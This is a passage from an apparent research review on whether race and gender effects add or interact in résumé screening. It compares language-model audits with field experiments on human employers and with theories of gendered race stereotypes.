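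| Study | Signal | Output | Models | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Names | Score from 0 to 100 | GPT-3.5 | Positive |
| Lippens | Names | Score from 1 to 100 | GPT-3.5 | Negative |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated labels | Choice between two | 20 aligned models | Near zero on average |
| Bone and colleagues | Names | Choice between two | 10 aligned models | Mixed, near zero on average |

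Stating race and gender as labels could make a test more likely to find additive effects. When a résumé lists them as separate items, a model may process them separately. A first name such as Jamal or Lakisha signals both at once and also carries associations of class and age. If those associations differ between Black men's and Black women's names, they could produce an interaction that race and gender themselves did not cause. Explicit labels might also trigger what a model learned in training about fair treatment, while a name might not. Labels are a cleaner signal but a less realistic one, because real applicants usually reveal their race through a name or other indirect cues.

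However, names cannot be the whole explanation. Bone and colleagues used about 500 names for each group and found no aligned model that placed younger Black men below younger White men. They did find significant contrasts in individual models, which suggests that using names may make it possible to detect interactions that are lost when results are averaged across models. But most of those contrasts have the opposite sign to the one An and colleagues found.

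Differences between models are a more promising explanation. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, only GPT-3.5 Turbo favored White names, by 2.12 percentage points. The two newer studies did not test GPT-3.5 or the other four models that An and colleagues added in 2025. A penalty for Black men could have disappeared in later models along with the general preference for White names.

That account has two weaknesses. VoxDev reports the bias against Black men in models from several developers, including models from 2024, so it was not unique to GPT-3.5. Lippens's negative contrast also came from GPT-3.5.

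The type of output may also matter. A choice between two candidates forces a model to express even a slight preference, whereas scores that cluster on multiples of five can hide or exaggerate a small difference. Lippens also used scores, so scoring alone does not produce an extra penalty for Black men. Bone and colleagues repeated their experiment with ratings from 1 to 10 and again found a bias against older applicants, but they did not report the race-gender interaction for that version.

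In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five newer models rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions and rank applicants in groups of four, using the same profiles each time. They found no significant difference between demographic groups in any of the three formats after correcting for multiple tests. They did not report whether the racial gap differed between men and women, so an interaction between race and gender could still depend on the format.

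The models that Wang and colleagues tested favored women when choosing whom to hire, but models can favor men when estimating salaries. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,484 résumés twelve identities, combining two genders with six racial or ethnic groups. Models asked to estimate salaries gave the male version a higher average estimate in every group, by 0.98% to 2.82% overall, depending on the model and its assigned role. A male advantage in every group is consistent with additivity, but there would be an interaction if its size differed between groups, for example 1% in one and 3% in another.

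None of these studies gave the same model both names and stated labels while also varying the output. Existing data from the gender experiment in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* could narrow down the explanation. The experiment covered all four groups and 13 models, and it used the same names and prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its successors. The paper reports only the overall gaps by race and by gender, but the four callback rates for each model would show whether the contrast changed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and later models.

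## The view that the pattern depends on the job

An average over many occupations can hide an interaction that helps a group in one job and hurts it in another. On this view, the sign of the interaction contrast depends on the kind of person associated with the job, whether by people or in the text a model learned from. *The Racialized and Gendered Workplace* (2020), which reports a hiring experiment in five European countries, points out that older theories leave out either occupation or race. Double jeopardy and similar hypotheses predict which gender suffers more ethnic discrimination without considering the occupation, while theories about women's perceived lack of fit with "male" jobs leave out race.

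### Gendered race stereotypes

The theory behind this view is that racial stereotypes are gendered. In *Gendered Races*, Galinsky, Hall and Cuddy (2013) divided 85 people into two groups. One group rated 99 traits from feminine to masculine on a 10-point scale, and the other picked ten traits that describe Asian, Black and White people. The traits picked for Black people had an average masculinity of 6.34, compared with 6.06 for White people and 5.41 for Asian people. The gap between the Asian and White averages was more than twice the gap between the Black and White averages, so the theory should predict larger effects for Asian applicants than for Black applicants.

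In a second experiment, the researchers flashed the word "Black", "White" or "Asian" too briefly for participants to notice, then timed how fast they recognized other words. After "Black", participants recognized words such as "muscular" in 580 milliseconds on average, compared with 690 after "White". After "Asian", they recognized words such as "gentle" in 517 milliseconds, compared with 598 after "White".

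Johnson, Freeman and Pauker (2012), in *Race is Gendered*, found a similar link in how people see faces. They showed 77 students 110 computer-generated faces of ambiguous sex, which varied in five steps from Black through White to Asian. Each step toward Asian raised the odds that a student would call the face female by about 25%. Johnson and colleagues suggest two causes, overlapping facial features and overlapping stereotypes. Only the stereotypes could affect a program that reads résumés, through its training text. Americans describe both Black people and men as aggressive, dominant and competitive, and both Asian people and women as shy and soft-spoken.

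In *MOSAIC* (2019), Hall, Hall and colleagues built these findings into a broader model. They propose that people judge someone by combining stereotypes about each category the person belongs to, about the combination itself, and about any "associated" category that one of these brings to mind. This can amplify or dilute a stereotype. If "Black" brings "male" to mind, for example, people would see a Black woman as less feminine than a White woman. Hall and colleagues use the model to explain why Black women face less backlash than White women for being assertive, yet are promoted less often and earn less.

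Like intersectional invisibility, MOSAIC can explain both an advantage and a disadvantage, which makes it hard to refute. In *A sociohistorical model of intersectional social category prototypes*, Lei, Foster-Hanson and Goh make the related complaint that gendered race theory, intersectional invisibility and a theory based on competition between men can all explain why Black women are punished less for dominance. They also point out that some stereotypes of Asian people are masculine (competent) and others feminine (submissive), and that none of the three theories deals well with Latino people.

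### Predictions for two jobs

Gendered race stereotypes do not by themselves produce an interaction between race and gender. Suppose employers rate applicants' masculinity at −2 for White women, −1 for Black women, +2 for White men and +3 for Black men. Every applicant starts with a score of 50. A male-typed job adds 5 points per unit of masculinity, and a female-typed job subtracts 5.

| Invented job | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Contrast |
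|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed | 60 | 40 | 65 | 45 | 0 |
| Female-typed | 40 | 60 | 35 | 55 | 0 |
| Male-typed, scores kept between 40 and 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 45 | +5 |
| Female-typed, scores kept between 40 and 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 55 | −5 |

In the top two rows, being Black adds 5 points in the male-typed job and subtracts 5 in the female-typed one. Within each job, the effect is the same for men and women, so the contrast is zero in both. Race and gender each interact with the job, but not with each other.

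The contrast changes sign only if perceived fit has limits. In the third row, White men already seem masculine enough, so Black men gain nothing from seeming more masculine, but Black women still gain relative to White women. In the bottom row, men already seem as unsuitable as possible, so only Black women lose by seeming more masculine. If an auditor averaged these two jobs, every group would score 50, with no race gap, gender gap or contrast.

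The example shows that discrimination can multiply across identities even when the underlying stereotypes do not, though *On Intersectionality* (2020) describes it as intuitive to assume that the stereotypes multiply too.

Moving Asian applicants one unit in the feminine direction mainly affects men. With the same limits, Asian men would score 55 in the male-typed job, 5 points below White men, and 45 in the female-typed job, 5 points above White men. Asian women would score the same as White women in both jobs.

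### Laboratory evidence on fit

Galinsky and colleagues tested the idea with 148 people, each of whom read one application for a leadership position. Participants placed the candidate in either a collaborative role or a role for someone fierce and competitive. The table gives the percentage who chose the competitive role.

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25 | 54 | 14 |
| Men | 48 | 32 | 17 |

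For Black and White candidates, the contrast is (54 − 25) − (32 − 48) = +45 points. Because there were only two roles, the contrast for the collaborative role is −45. The sign therefore changes with the job, as this view predicts.

However, 16 of the 45 points come from participants choosing the competitive role less often for Black men than for White men, which contradicts the theory. Galinsky and colleagues call this an anomaly and suggest that participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, since the collaborative role sounded more attractive. The experiment was also small, with about 25 people per group, so the contrast has a standard error of roughly 19 points. The researchers' test of the interaction, which included Asian candidates, gave p = 0.07. Every candidate also got a leadership role, so the experiment measured which role participants thought a candidate suited, not whether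 they would hire the candidate.

*Does Your "Gender Profile" Include Your Race?* (Myers, 2015) summarizes five follow-up studies from 2015 by Erika Hall, Galinsky and Katherine Phillips. Participants judged Asian women the best fit for a librarian job and the worst for a campus security patrol, and Black men the best fit for the patrol and the worst for the library. White candidates fell in between. This ranking supports the theory, but it also follows from the top two rows of the invented table, where the contrast is zero.

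Another set of experiments complicates the prediction for Asian women. *Identical applicant but different outcomes* compared ratings of the same Asian American woman for science and technology jobs after subtly drawing attention to either her race or her gender. Men rated her as more hirable when the focus was on her race. If "Asian" mainly suggested femininity, emphasizing it should not have helped her in a male-typed field. The stereotype that Asians are competent is a likelier explanation.

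The size of any interaction may also depend on which qualities a job calls for. Heiserman's *Intersectional complexity in stereotype content* measured stereotypes of 360 combinations of gender, race, age, class and sexuality with 1,762 respondents. The separate effects of these characteristics explained most of the variation between combinations in perceived competence, but only about a third of the variation in perceived warmth. If hiring follows these stereotypes, interactions should be larger in jobs that call for warmth, such as nursing or human resources, than in jobs that employers fill on technical skill.

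### Pedulla's salary experiment

Two stereotypes can also cancel each other out. Princeton University's *Negative stereotypes can cancel each other out on résumés* (2014) describes a study in which the sociologist David Pedulla asked 231 White Americans to suggest a starting salary for an assistant manager at a large retail store. Each saw one of four résumés, in which the applicant was named either Brad Miller or Darnell Jackson and had been president of either the "Student Advisory Council" or the "Gay Student Advisory Council".

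Respondents offered gay White men $6,014 less than straight White men, and they also offered straight Black men less. Pacific Standard's *When Stereotypes Cancel Each Other Out* reports that respondents offered gay Black men over $6,000 more than straight Black men, about as much as they offered straight White men. If the two penalties had added up, gay Black men would have received the lowest offers. The effect of being gay differed by more than $12,000 between Black and White applicants. Respondents also saw gay Black men as less threatening than straight Black men, which explained part of the difference.

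This is good evidence that the content of stereotypes matters as well as their number. It is weaker evidence that the pattern depends on the job, because all the applicants were men seeking the same job. The offset may not extend to other settings. *Race, Sexual Orientation, and Intersectionality in Distributive Negotiation Outcomes for Men*, an experiment with 3,000 inquiries to car sellers on Craigslist, found that sellers were less polite to Black men, gay or straight, than to straight White men.

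### The Bloomberg ranking test

In 2024, Bloomberg News ran the best-known test of this view on language models. Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, a critique for the interview-practice company interviewing.io, describes the design. Reporters created eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs and gave each résumé a name from one of eight groups, with 100 names per group: Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked the eight résumés about 1,000 times for each job. If names had no effect, each group would rank first 12.5% of the time.

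The groups GPT favored changed with the job. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, GPT ranked Asian women's names first for a financial analyst job more than twice as often as Black men's. For a human resources job, it favored women's names and ranked Hispanic women's first nearly twice as often as those of any group of men. It ranked Black women's names first for a software engineering job 11% of the time.

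Lerner objected that Bloomberg had not tested whether chance could explain the gaps. In Lerner's reanalysis, GPT-3.5's choices differed significantly from an even split for the financial analyst and human resources jobs, but not for software engineering (p = 0.47) or retail management (p = 0.22). None of GPT-4's four results was significant. The critique's headline, that ChatGPT "isn't racist", overstates these findings, since two of the four GPT-3.5 results were significant. But the 11% figure for Black women is well within what chance would produce.

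Lerner's test checks whether any of the eight groups departs from 12.5%, so it does not measure the interaction contrast. With 1,000 rankings, the interaction contrast between Black and White applicants has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. To be significant in one job, it would have to exceed 4.4 points, about a third of each group's expected share. The test therefore shows that GPT-3.5's ranking of the groups changed with the job, but there were too few rankings to show whether the contrast changed sign. The financial analyst result fits the stereotype of Asian competence better than that of Asian femininity.

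### Scoring and writing résumés in *The Silicon Ceiling*

*The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) modeled its test on Bloomberg's but covered more jobs. It used one résumé for each of ten occupations, from mechanical engineer (8.5% women) to administrative assistant (92.5% women), and 32 names, four for each of the eight groups. GPT-3.5 scored each combination of résumé and name from 1 to 100, 50 times with each of three prompts, which produced 48,000 scores. The table gives the interaction contrast in points for each group compared with White applicants.

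| Prompt | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| Willingness to interview | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| Willingness to hire | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

None of the nine contrasts is significant, and the standard errors are small enough to exclude contrasts beyond about 0.7 points. This seems to be good evidence for additivity on average across occupations. However, the regression did not let the contrast vary by occupation, so opposite contrasts in different occupations could have canceled out.

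The results by occupation are mixed. Women scored higher than men only in majority-women occupations, and only when the prompt asked about hiring. Armstrong and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 scored White names higher in occupations where White people are overrepresented, but their regressions do not clearly support this. One variable appears to be the share of the applicant's own racial group in the occupation. Its coefficient is negative for overall ratings (−0.014 per percentage point, p = 0.001), so applicants scored slightly lower where their group was more common. The coefficient is positive but not significant for interviews, and close to zero for hiring.

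Stereotypes were much clearer when GPT-3.5 wrote the résumés itself, given only a name. The researchers collected ten résumés for each name. The model assigned most computing and engineering jobs to men, especially Asian men, and no engineering jobs to Black names. White women's résumés had 16 months less experience than White men's. So the model had learned associations between jobs and groups that hardly affected its scores for finished résumés. The link between Asian men and computing is also hard to explain by femininity.

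*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) likewise found strong associations between groups and occupations when models had to recommend a person for each of 40 occupations. One model gave 85.5% of its recommendations for teacher to one of the eight groups, and 48.5% of those for software engineer to another.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer audits give good evidence that gender effects depend on the job. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several open models to choose between equally qualified men and women for 332,044 real job postings. The models recommended women less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in female-associated ones. Galos and Coppock (2023) reanalyzed earlier hiring experiments one occupation at a time and confirmed a similar tendency among human employers, with an occupation's gender composition predicting gender bias.

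The view also requires the race gap to differ between men and women in a way that changes with the job. Several audits collected data on race and occupation but did not report whether it does. *FAIRE* (2025) scored names from four racial groups across ten fields. In one model, Asian names lowered the score by 0.04 points in one field and 0.77 in another, but these figures combine men and women. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one DeepSeek model raised scores for a human resources résumé only when it had a woman's name, and one version of ChatGPT raised scores for an underqualified résumé only when it had a Black name. The audit reports race and gender results separately, and its résumés differ in quality as well as occupation.

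*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 400 first names from White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian groups. For the same orthopedic surgeon's résumé, the Nemotron model gave a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Yet when asked to invent names for orthopedic surgeons in India, models rarely produced women's names. As in *The Silicon Ceiling*, the groups a model associates with a job are a poor guide to which groups it scores highly for that job.

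### Evidence that the pattern holds across jobs

VoxDev reports that the preference for women and the penalty for Black men in An and colleagues' study persisted from male-dominated to female-dominated occupations. If the job determined the sign of the contrast, the positive contrast they found for GPT-3.5 should have reversed in some kinds of jobs. The jobs were all entry-level, but they varied in gender makeup, the dimension that matters most to gendered race theory, and the theory's prediction failed.

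Wilson and Caliskan also found that their embedding models' preferences did not follow the makeup of each occupation's workforce. The penalty for Black men appeared even in male-typed occupations, where they should have an advantage under gendered race theory. Kitahara and Yamaguchi link such intersectional biases to a "gendered race prototype" hypothesis, but a penalty that appears in every occupation fits the subordinate male target hypothesis better. Among women, the result depended more on the model than on the job.

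Wang and colleagues' near-zero average contrast in aligned models is weaker evidence against this view. Their standard error is about 0.012 across 177 occupations, so the standard deviation of the estimated contrasts between occupations is at most about 0.16 (0.012 × √177). Some of that variation is noise, but a true standard deviation even half that size would be as large as the average advantage for Black candidates. The contrast could therefore be clearly positive in some occupations and clearly negative in others.

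### What a decisive test would vary

Testing this view means subtracting the contrast in female-typed jobs from the contrast in male-typed jobs. The standard error of this difference is twice that of a single contrast from the same total sample, so detecting it takes four times as many applications as detecting a single contrast of the same size. A full reversal is easier to detect because it produces a larger difference. If the contrast is +4 points in one type of job and −4 in the other, the difference is 8 points, which takes no more applications to detect than a constant contrast of 4 points.

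The test should vary a job's gender image while holding its pay, required skills and racial makeup constant. Real occupations differ in all of these at once, so comparing engineers with nurses is not enough. Researchers could write two versions of each job description, one stressing competition and the other cooperation, much as Galinsky and colleagues did with their leadership roles. They would then repeat this across many occupations, since any one pair of descriptions could have its own quirks.

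Studies should vary concern about safety or theft separately from whether a job is male-typed. For a security job, gendered race theory predicts an advantage for Black men, while the subordinate male target hypothesis predicts a penalty. Testing a male-typed job with little such concern would distinguish between the two explanations.

The applicants should include Asian men and women, because the theory predicts the largest stereotype effects for them. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) already uses a suitable set of 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups, with the same surnames for men and women of each race. Hispanic names would be useful for comparison, although the theory makes no clear prediction for them.

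Wang and colleagues' existing data could be used for a first test with little extra work. If their 177 occupations were split into a more male half and a more female half, the difference between the two halves' contrasts would have a standard error of about 0.024. If the contrast were +0.05 in one half and −0.05 in the other, the difference of 0.10 would be about four standard errors from zero.

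## What field experiments on human employers show

To tell whether a screening model copies human bias, or whether it would treat applicants better or worse than recruiters do, we need to know how recruiters treat applicants. The best evidence comes from name audits of real employers.

### Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known American name audit in 2004. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) call it seminal in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. From July 2001 to May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four résumés, two with White names and two with Black names. The callback rate was 9.65% for résumés with White names and 6.45% for those with Black names.

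By race and gender, the rates were 9.89% for White women, 8.87% for White men, 6.63% for Black women and 5.83% for Black men. The race gap was 3.26 percentage points among women and 3.04 among men, so the interaction contrast is −0.22 percentage points. The contrast is very slightly positive in ratios, since Black women's rate was 67% of White women's and Black men's was 66% of White men's.

These figures look additive, but they are too noisy to establish that the effects are. If we treat the résumés as independent, the contrast has a standard error of about 1.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from −3.7 to +3.3. An extra penalty as large as the whole race gap, for either Black women or Black men, would fit the data.

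Bertrand and Mullainathan also used women's names for both sales and administrative jobs, but men's names almost only for sales. Among women, the race gap was 3.91 points in administrative jobs and 1.54 in sales. In sales alone, the contrast between men and women is +1.50 points, with a standard error of about 2.3. The sign of the contrast therefore depends on whether the administrative jobs are included, and neither result is distinguishable from zero. At these callback rates, detecting a contrast of 1.5 points would take about 39,000 applications, eight times the number in the study.

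### Kline, Rose and Walters's 108 companies

Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies, starting in late 2019 and pausing for several months during the pandemic. They sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county. For each job, they sent four pairs of applications, with one White name and one Black name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the White applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants.

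A woman's name raised the contact rate by 0.7 percentage points among White applicants and lowered it by 0.7 points among Black applicants. The difference between these effects is −1.41 points (standard error 0.58), or −0.079 in log odds, and both estimates are 2.4 standard errors from zero. If half of the applicants in each racial group were women, the gap between White and Black applicants was about 2.8 points among women and 1.4 among men, and Black women had the lowest contact rate of the four groups.

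An audit of gender alone would have found nothing here, because the average difference between men and women was almost exactly zero.

The negative contrast is the strongest evidence from human employers that Black women bear an extra penalty, but its strength depends somewhat on how many tests one corrects for. Kline and colleagues checked whether race interacts with eight résumé characteristics, including gender, age, club memberships and pronouns. The interaction with gender has a p-value of about 0.015, or about 0.12 after a simple correction for eight tests. Their joint test of all eight gives p = 0.065, which they take as a sign that the interactions are not just noise. Correcting for all eight is strict, though, because theorists had singled out race and gender long before the experiment.

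The other significant interaction involved membership in an LGBTQ club. It carried a 1.6-point penalty for White applicants but had no significant effect on Black applicants, which resembles the offset in Pedulla's salary experiment.

Kline and colleagues also found no significant differences between first names within any of the four groups. Repeated names are therefore less of a concern in their experiment than in Lippens's audit of ChatGPT, where differences between individual names were large.

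Both gaps varied widely among companies. The race gap averaged 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies after adjustment for sampling error. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The gender gap varied even more, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Apparel stores tended to favor women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favor men. Industry explained about half of the variation between companies in each gap.

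Some employers favored men and others favored women, even though the average gender gap was zero. A model trained to imitate their decisions would have had examples of both. The gaps varied little with the outside vendor that ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies.

### Braun and colleagues' 36,880 applications

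Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, tested employers hiring new college graduates. They sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 online advertisements from 4,969 firms across the United States. Each advertisement received four résumés with randomly assigned names, degrees, internships and skills. The names signaled Black, Hispanic and White men and women.

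White men had a callback rate of 14.9%. The table gives the other groups' differences from White men in percentage points, and the contrast.

| | All jobs | Management | Business and finance | Sales | Office and administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | −0.4 | −3.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Black men | −2.1 | −5.1 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Sum of these two | −2.5 | −8.4 | −1.5 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
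| Black women | −1.4 | −4.6 | +0.3 | −1.6 | −2.2 |
| Contrast | +1.1 | +3.8 | +1.8 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| Approximate standard error | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Braun and colleagues give standard errors for each group's gap but not for the contrast. When the groups are similar in size, the contrast's standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single gap, and the bottom row uses this multiple.

Across all jobs, Black women did 1.1 points better than the sum of the race and gender gaps predicts. That difference is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so it does not rule out additivity. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to +2.5, so any average extra penalty on Black women is probably small. Log ratios give a similar result, with a contrast of +0.08 across all jobs, +0.26 in management and −0.13 in office work.

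The contrast is positive in three of the four occupation groups and negative in office work. A rough test of whether the four contrasts are equal gives a p-value of about 0.1, so chance could explain the difference in sign. Braun and colleagues did show that the gaps themselves differ between occupation groups. A Black man applying for management jobs had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a White man got from five.

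The management figures also show why a positive contrast is not always evidence that employers target Black men. Black men were 5.1 points behind White men, Black women 4.6, Hispanic men 4.0 and White women 3.3. Black women, who differed from White men in both race and gender, were no further behind than Black men. Employers who preferred White men to everyone else would produce this pattern. If they gave White men a 4-point advantage and treated the other groups alike, the contrast would be +4.

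The choice of names may have increased the contrast. Each group had only two names, and those for Black women were Kiara Banks and Jasmin Booker. Braun and colleagues note that people identify Kiara and Jasmin as Black less often than Darius, one of the men's names, though the surnames strengthen the signal. If some employers did not realize that these women were Black, the experiment would understate the race gap among women. A quirk of a single name could also have affected the results, and the standard errors do not account for this.

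### The role of subjective judgment

Braun and colleagues argue that discrimination grows when employers rely on subjective judgment. In their model, an employer combines two estimates of an applicant's productivity, one based on a subjective impression, such as how well the person seems to fit the job, and one based on verifiable information, such as a certificate or a test score.

The subjective estimate contains random error with variance *B* for White men and *B*/π for another group, where π is between 0 and 1. A lower π means that employers read that group's applications less accurately. The verifiable estimate is equally accurate for everyone. If the employer gives the subjective estimate a weight of *E*, the error variance for the other group exceeds the variance for White men by

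*E*² × *B* × (1/π − 1)

Employers have less confidence in their assessments of a group when those assessments are noisier, so fewer applicants from that group meet a high standard for a callback. Management jobs require leadership and analysis, which are hard to verify from a résumé, so both *E* and *B* are large. Routine office jobs have clearer criteria, and the gap is smaller.

The model does not determine whether race and gender penalties add, because each group has its own π. But it limits how the contrast can change between jobs. To a first approximation, each group's gap is a constant for that group multiplied by a factor for the job. The contrast should then be larger in management than in office work but have the same sign in both. If the model is right, the negative contrast in office work would be due to chance, which is consistent with the data.

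Braun and colleagues tested the explanation using the randomly assigned credentials. In jobs that rely less on subjective judgment, an internship involving sales and client contact narrowed the gap between White men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data-analysis skills together narrowed it by 3.7. The gap in those jobs was only about 2 points, so the estimates imply that these credentials closed it. In jobs that rely more on subjective judgment, neither credential narrowed the gap.

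After correction for six tests, only the internship's effect differed significantly between the two kinds of job. Study abroad also raised callbacks overall but did not narrow the gap in either kind of job. The comparison between occupations is weaker still, because a few large occupations provide most of the data, and an analysis that accounts for this gives p = 0.15. The credential test also groups White women with Black and Hispanic applicants, so it helps explain White men's advantage but provides little evidence about how race and gender combine.

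Braun and colleagues ran a check relevant to the view that the pattern depends on the job. They found no evidence that discrimination varied with each group's share of an occupation's workforce. It should have varied if employers judged applicants by who usually does a job.

The applications date from 2016 and 2017, before algorithmic screening became as common as it is now. Braun and colleagues predict that such software will narrow gaps where it replaces subjective review of résumés. That seems plausible for a program that checks licenses or test scores. It is less clear for a language model used to rate a candidate's overall fit, since that is the kind of loosely defined judgment that Braun and colleagues blame for the gaps.

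### How the American results compare

In all three American experiments, Black applicants got fewer callbacks than White applicants of the same gender, but the contrast differed across the experiments. The first three numerical columns are in percentage points, and the last two give the Black callback rate as a percentage of the White one.

| Experiment | Race gap, women | Race gap, men | Contrast (standard error) | Black/White rate, women | Black/White rate, men |
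|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | −3.3 | −3.0 | −0.2 (1.8) | 67% | 66% |
| Kline and colleagues | −2.8 | −1.4 | −1.4 (0.6) | 89% | 94% |
| Braun and colleagues | −1.0 | −2.1 | +1.1 (0.7) | 93% | 86% |

The contrasts in the two larger experiments differ by 2.5 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless individual names affected Braun and colleagues' results. The precision-weighted average of all three contrasts is about −0.4, with a standard error of 0.4. This average is consistent with additivity mostly because two results with opposite signs offset each other.

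The type of job is one possible reason. Kline and colleagues applied for entry-level work at very large companies, while Braun and colleagues looked for jobs suited to new college graduates at thousands of mostly different firms. The contrast in Braun and colleagues' office jobs, −1.0, is close to Kline and colleagues' −1.4. Perhaps Black women face an extra penalty in routine work but not in professional work. This would be the opposite of what we would expect if employers mainly associated Black women with low-status jobs. But the experiments also differ in period, names and employers, so the comparison can only suggest that the type of job matters.

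### European experiments

European researchers have more often found larger ethnic penalties for men, although most of the groups they study are immigrants or their descendants. For *The Reverse Gender Gap in Ethnic Discrimination*, Arai, Bursell and Nekby sent pairs of applications to employers in the Stockholm area in 2006 and 2007. The applicants in each pair were of the same gender, one with a Swedish name and one with an Arabic name. The jobs were for computer specialists, drivers, accountants, high school teachers and assistant nurses.

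In an experiment with 283 pairs of equally strong CVs, having an Arabic name rather than a Swedish one lowered the callback rate by about 20 percentage points for both men and women. Women with Swedish names got 2.4 times as many callbacks as women with Arabic names, compared with 1.8 times among men, but the difference between these ratios was not significant.

Arai and colleagues then sent another 292 pairs in which the Arabic-named applicant had one to three more years of relevant experience. The ratio among women fell to 1.2 and was no longer significant. Among men it was 2.6, and Arabic-named men were still 27 percentage points behind. So the contrast in percentage points was close to zero when the CVs were equal and clearly positive when the Arabic-named applicants had stronger ones.

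They suggest that employers picture a man when they think of people with Arabic backgrounds, and that work experience counters the stereotype of Arabic women as confined to the home but does not offset the stereotype of Arabic men. This explanation fits the results, but much of the change among women came from a small sample of assistant nurses, where the ratio fell from 7 to 1.

The result also matters for audits, since the interaction may depend on how strong the résumés are. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' tests of language models, in which race and gender mattered more for candidates with strong skills.

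*The Racialized and Gendered Workplace* lists other experiments that also find larger penalties for minority men, including Bursell's *The Multiple Burdens of Foreign-Named Men* (2014) and a 2018 experiment by Dahl and Krog. In another Swedish experiment, with 5,641 applications, employers discriminated more against foreign-named men than against foreign-named women, and both male and female recruiters discriminated against foreign names. Rivalry between men does not easily explain the female recruiters' bias. Supporters of the subordinate male target hypothesis have since argued that women can be just as biased against men of other groups, but out of fear rather than rivalry.

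*The Racialized and Gendered Workplace* gives the clearest evidence from human employers that the pattern depends on the job. Di Stasio and Larsen analyzed responses to fictitious applicants in five countries. The applicants were White people without a migrant background and migrants from four groups: White, Black, Asian, and a combined group from the Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan.

In female-typed jobs, employers preferred White women to White men, but women of color had no advantage over men of the same race. The contrast can be rearranged as the gender gap among Black applicants minus the gender gap among White applicants:

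(Black women − Black men) − (White women − White men)

If Black women and Black men fare equally well and White women fare better than White men, the contrast is negative. In male-typed jobs, Black and Middle Eastern men faced the strongest racial discrimination, which implies a positive contrast.

Gendered race theory can also produce these signs, but it predicts that Black men do well in male-typed jobs, where these employers discriminated against them most. Di Stasio and Larsen suggest that male-typed jobs draw attention to Black men's stereotyped masculinity and make it seem threatening. Their explanation combines the subordinate male target hypothesis with the idea that discrimination depends on the type of job. They also caution that the ethnic hierarchy in Europe, where Middle Eastern people are among the most stigmatized groups, differs from America's.

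### Reviews of many experiments

Reviews differ on whether ethnic discrimination varies by gender. Arai and colleagues report that Sidanius and Pratto reviewed field experiments from several countries and found average discrimination rates of 29.5% against minority men and 22.5% against minority women. However, a 2016 meta-analysis by Zschirnt and Ruedin found no systematic gender difference in ethnic discrimination in hiring. Di Stasio and Larsen take that result as a sign that the difference depends on the occupation or the minority group, but it would also be consistent with additive effects everywhere.

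### Whether there is one human pattern to copy

Human employers show no single pattern of interaction for a model to copy. Employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment penalized Black women more than the sum of the separate race and gender penalties predicts, those in Braun and colleagues' experiment if anything penalized them less than that, and in Europe the sign of the interaction changed with the type of job. A researcher who finds either a positive or a negative contrast in a model can therefore cite an experiment with human employers that agrees with it, so such agreement is weak evidence that the model learned the pattern from human hiring.

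The race penalty is a better test of whether models imitate employers, because it appears for both men and women in all three American experiments. But GPT-3.5 scored Black women above White women in An and colleagues' audit, and most of the newer models tend to favor Black candidates of both genders. Imitation of employers' average behavior cannot explain these preferences.

A benchmark for a particular screening program therefore has to come from similar jobs, applicants and employers. For a company hiring retail staff, Kline and colleagues' results are the closer match, so an auditor should look especially for a penalty on Black women. For graduate management jobs, Braun and colleagues' results are a reason to check whether the program favors White men over everyone else.

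## Whether the pattern comes from training text or from alignment training

Imitation of employers cannot explain why recent models prefer Black and female applicants, so the preference probably comes from something else in their training. A language model first learns to predict general text, which produces the base model. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and norms, which produces the aligned model. An interaction between race and gender could arise at either stage. The model could learn stereotypes about Black women or Black men from text, or alignment training could shift it toward groups that the training examples present as disadvantaged, more strongly for some combinations of race and gender than for others.

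### Stereotypes about combined groups in text

Researchers have looked for such stereotypes in word embeddings, which give each word its own list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, used GloVe, a set of embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. For a word *w* and two sets of first names, *A* and *B*, they calculated

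(mean similarity of *w* to *A* − mean similarity of *w* to *B*) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities

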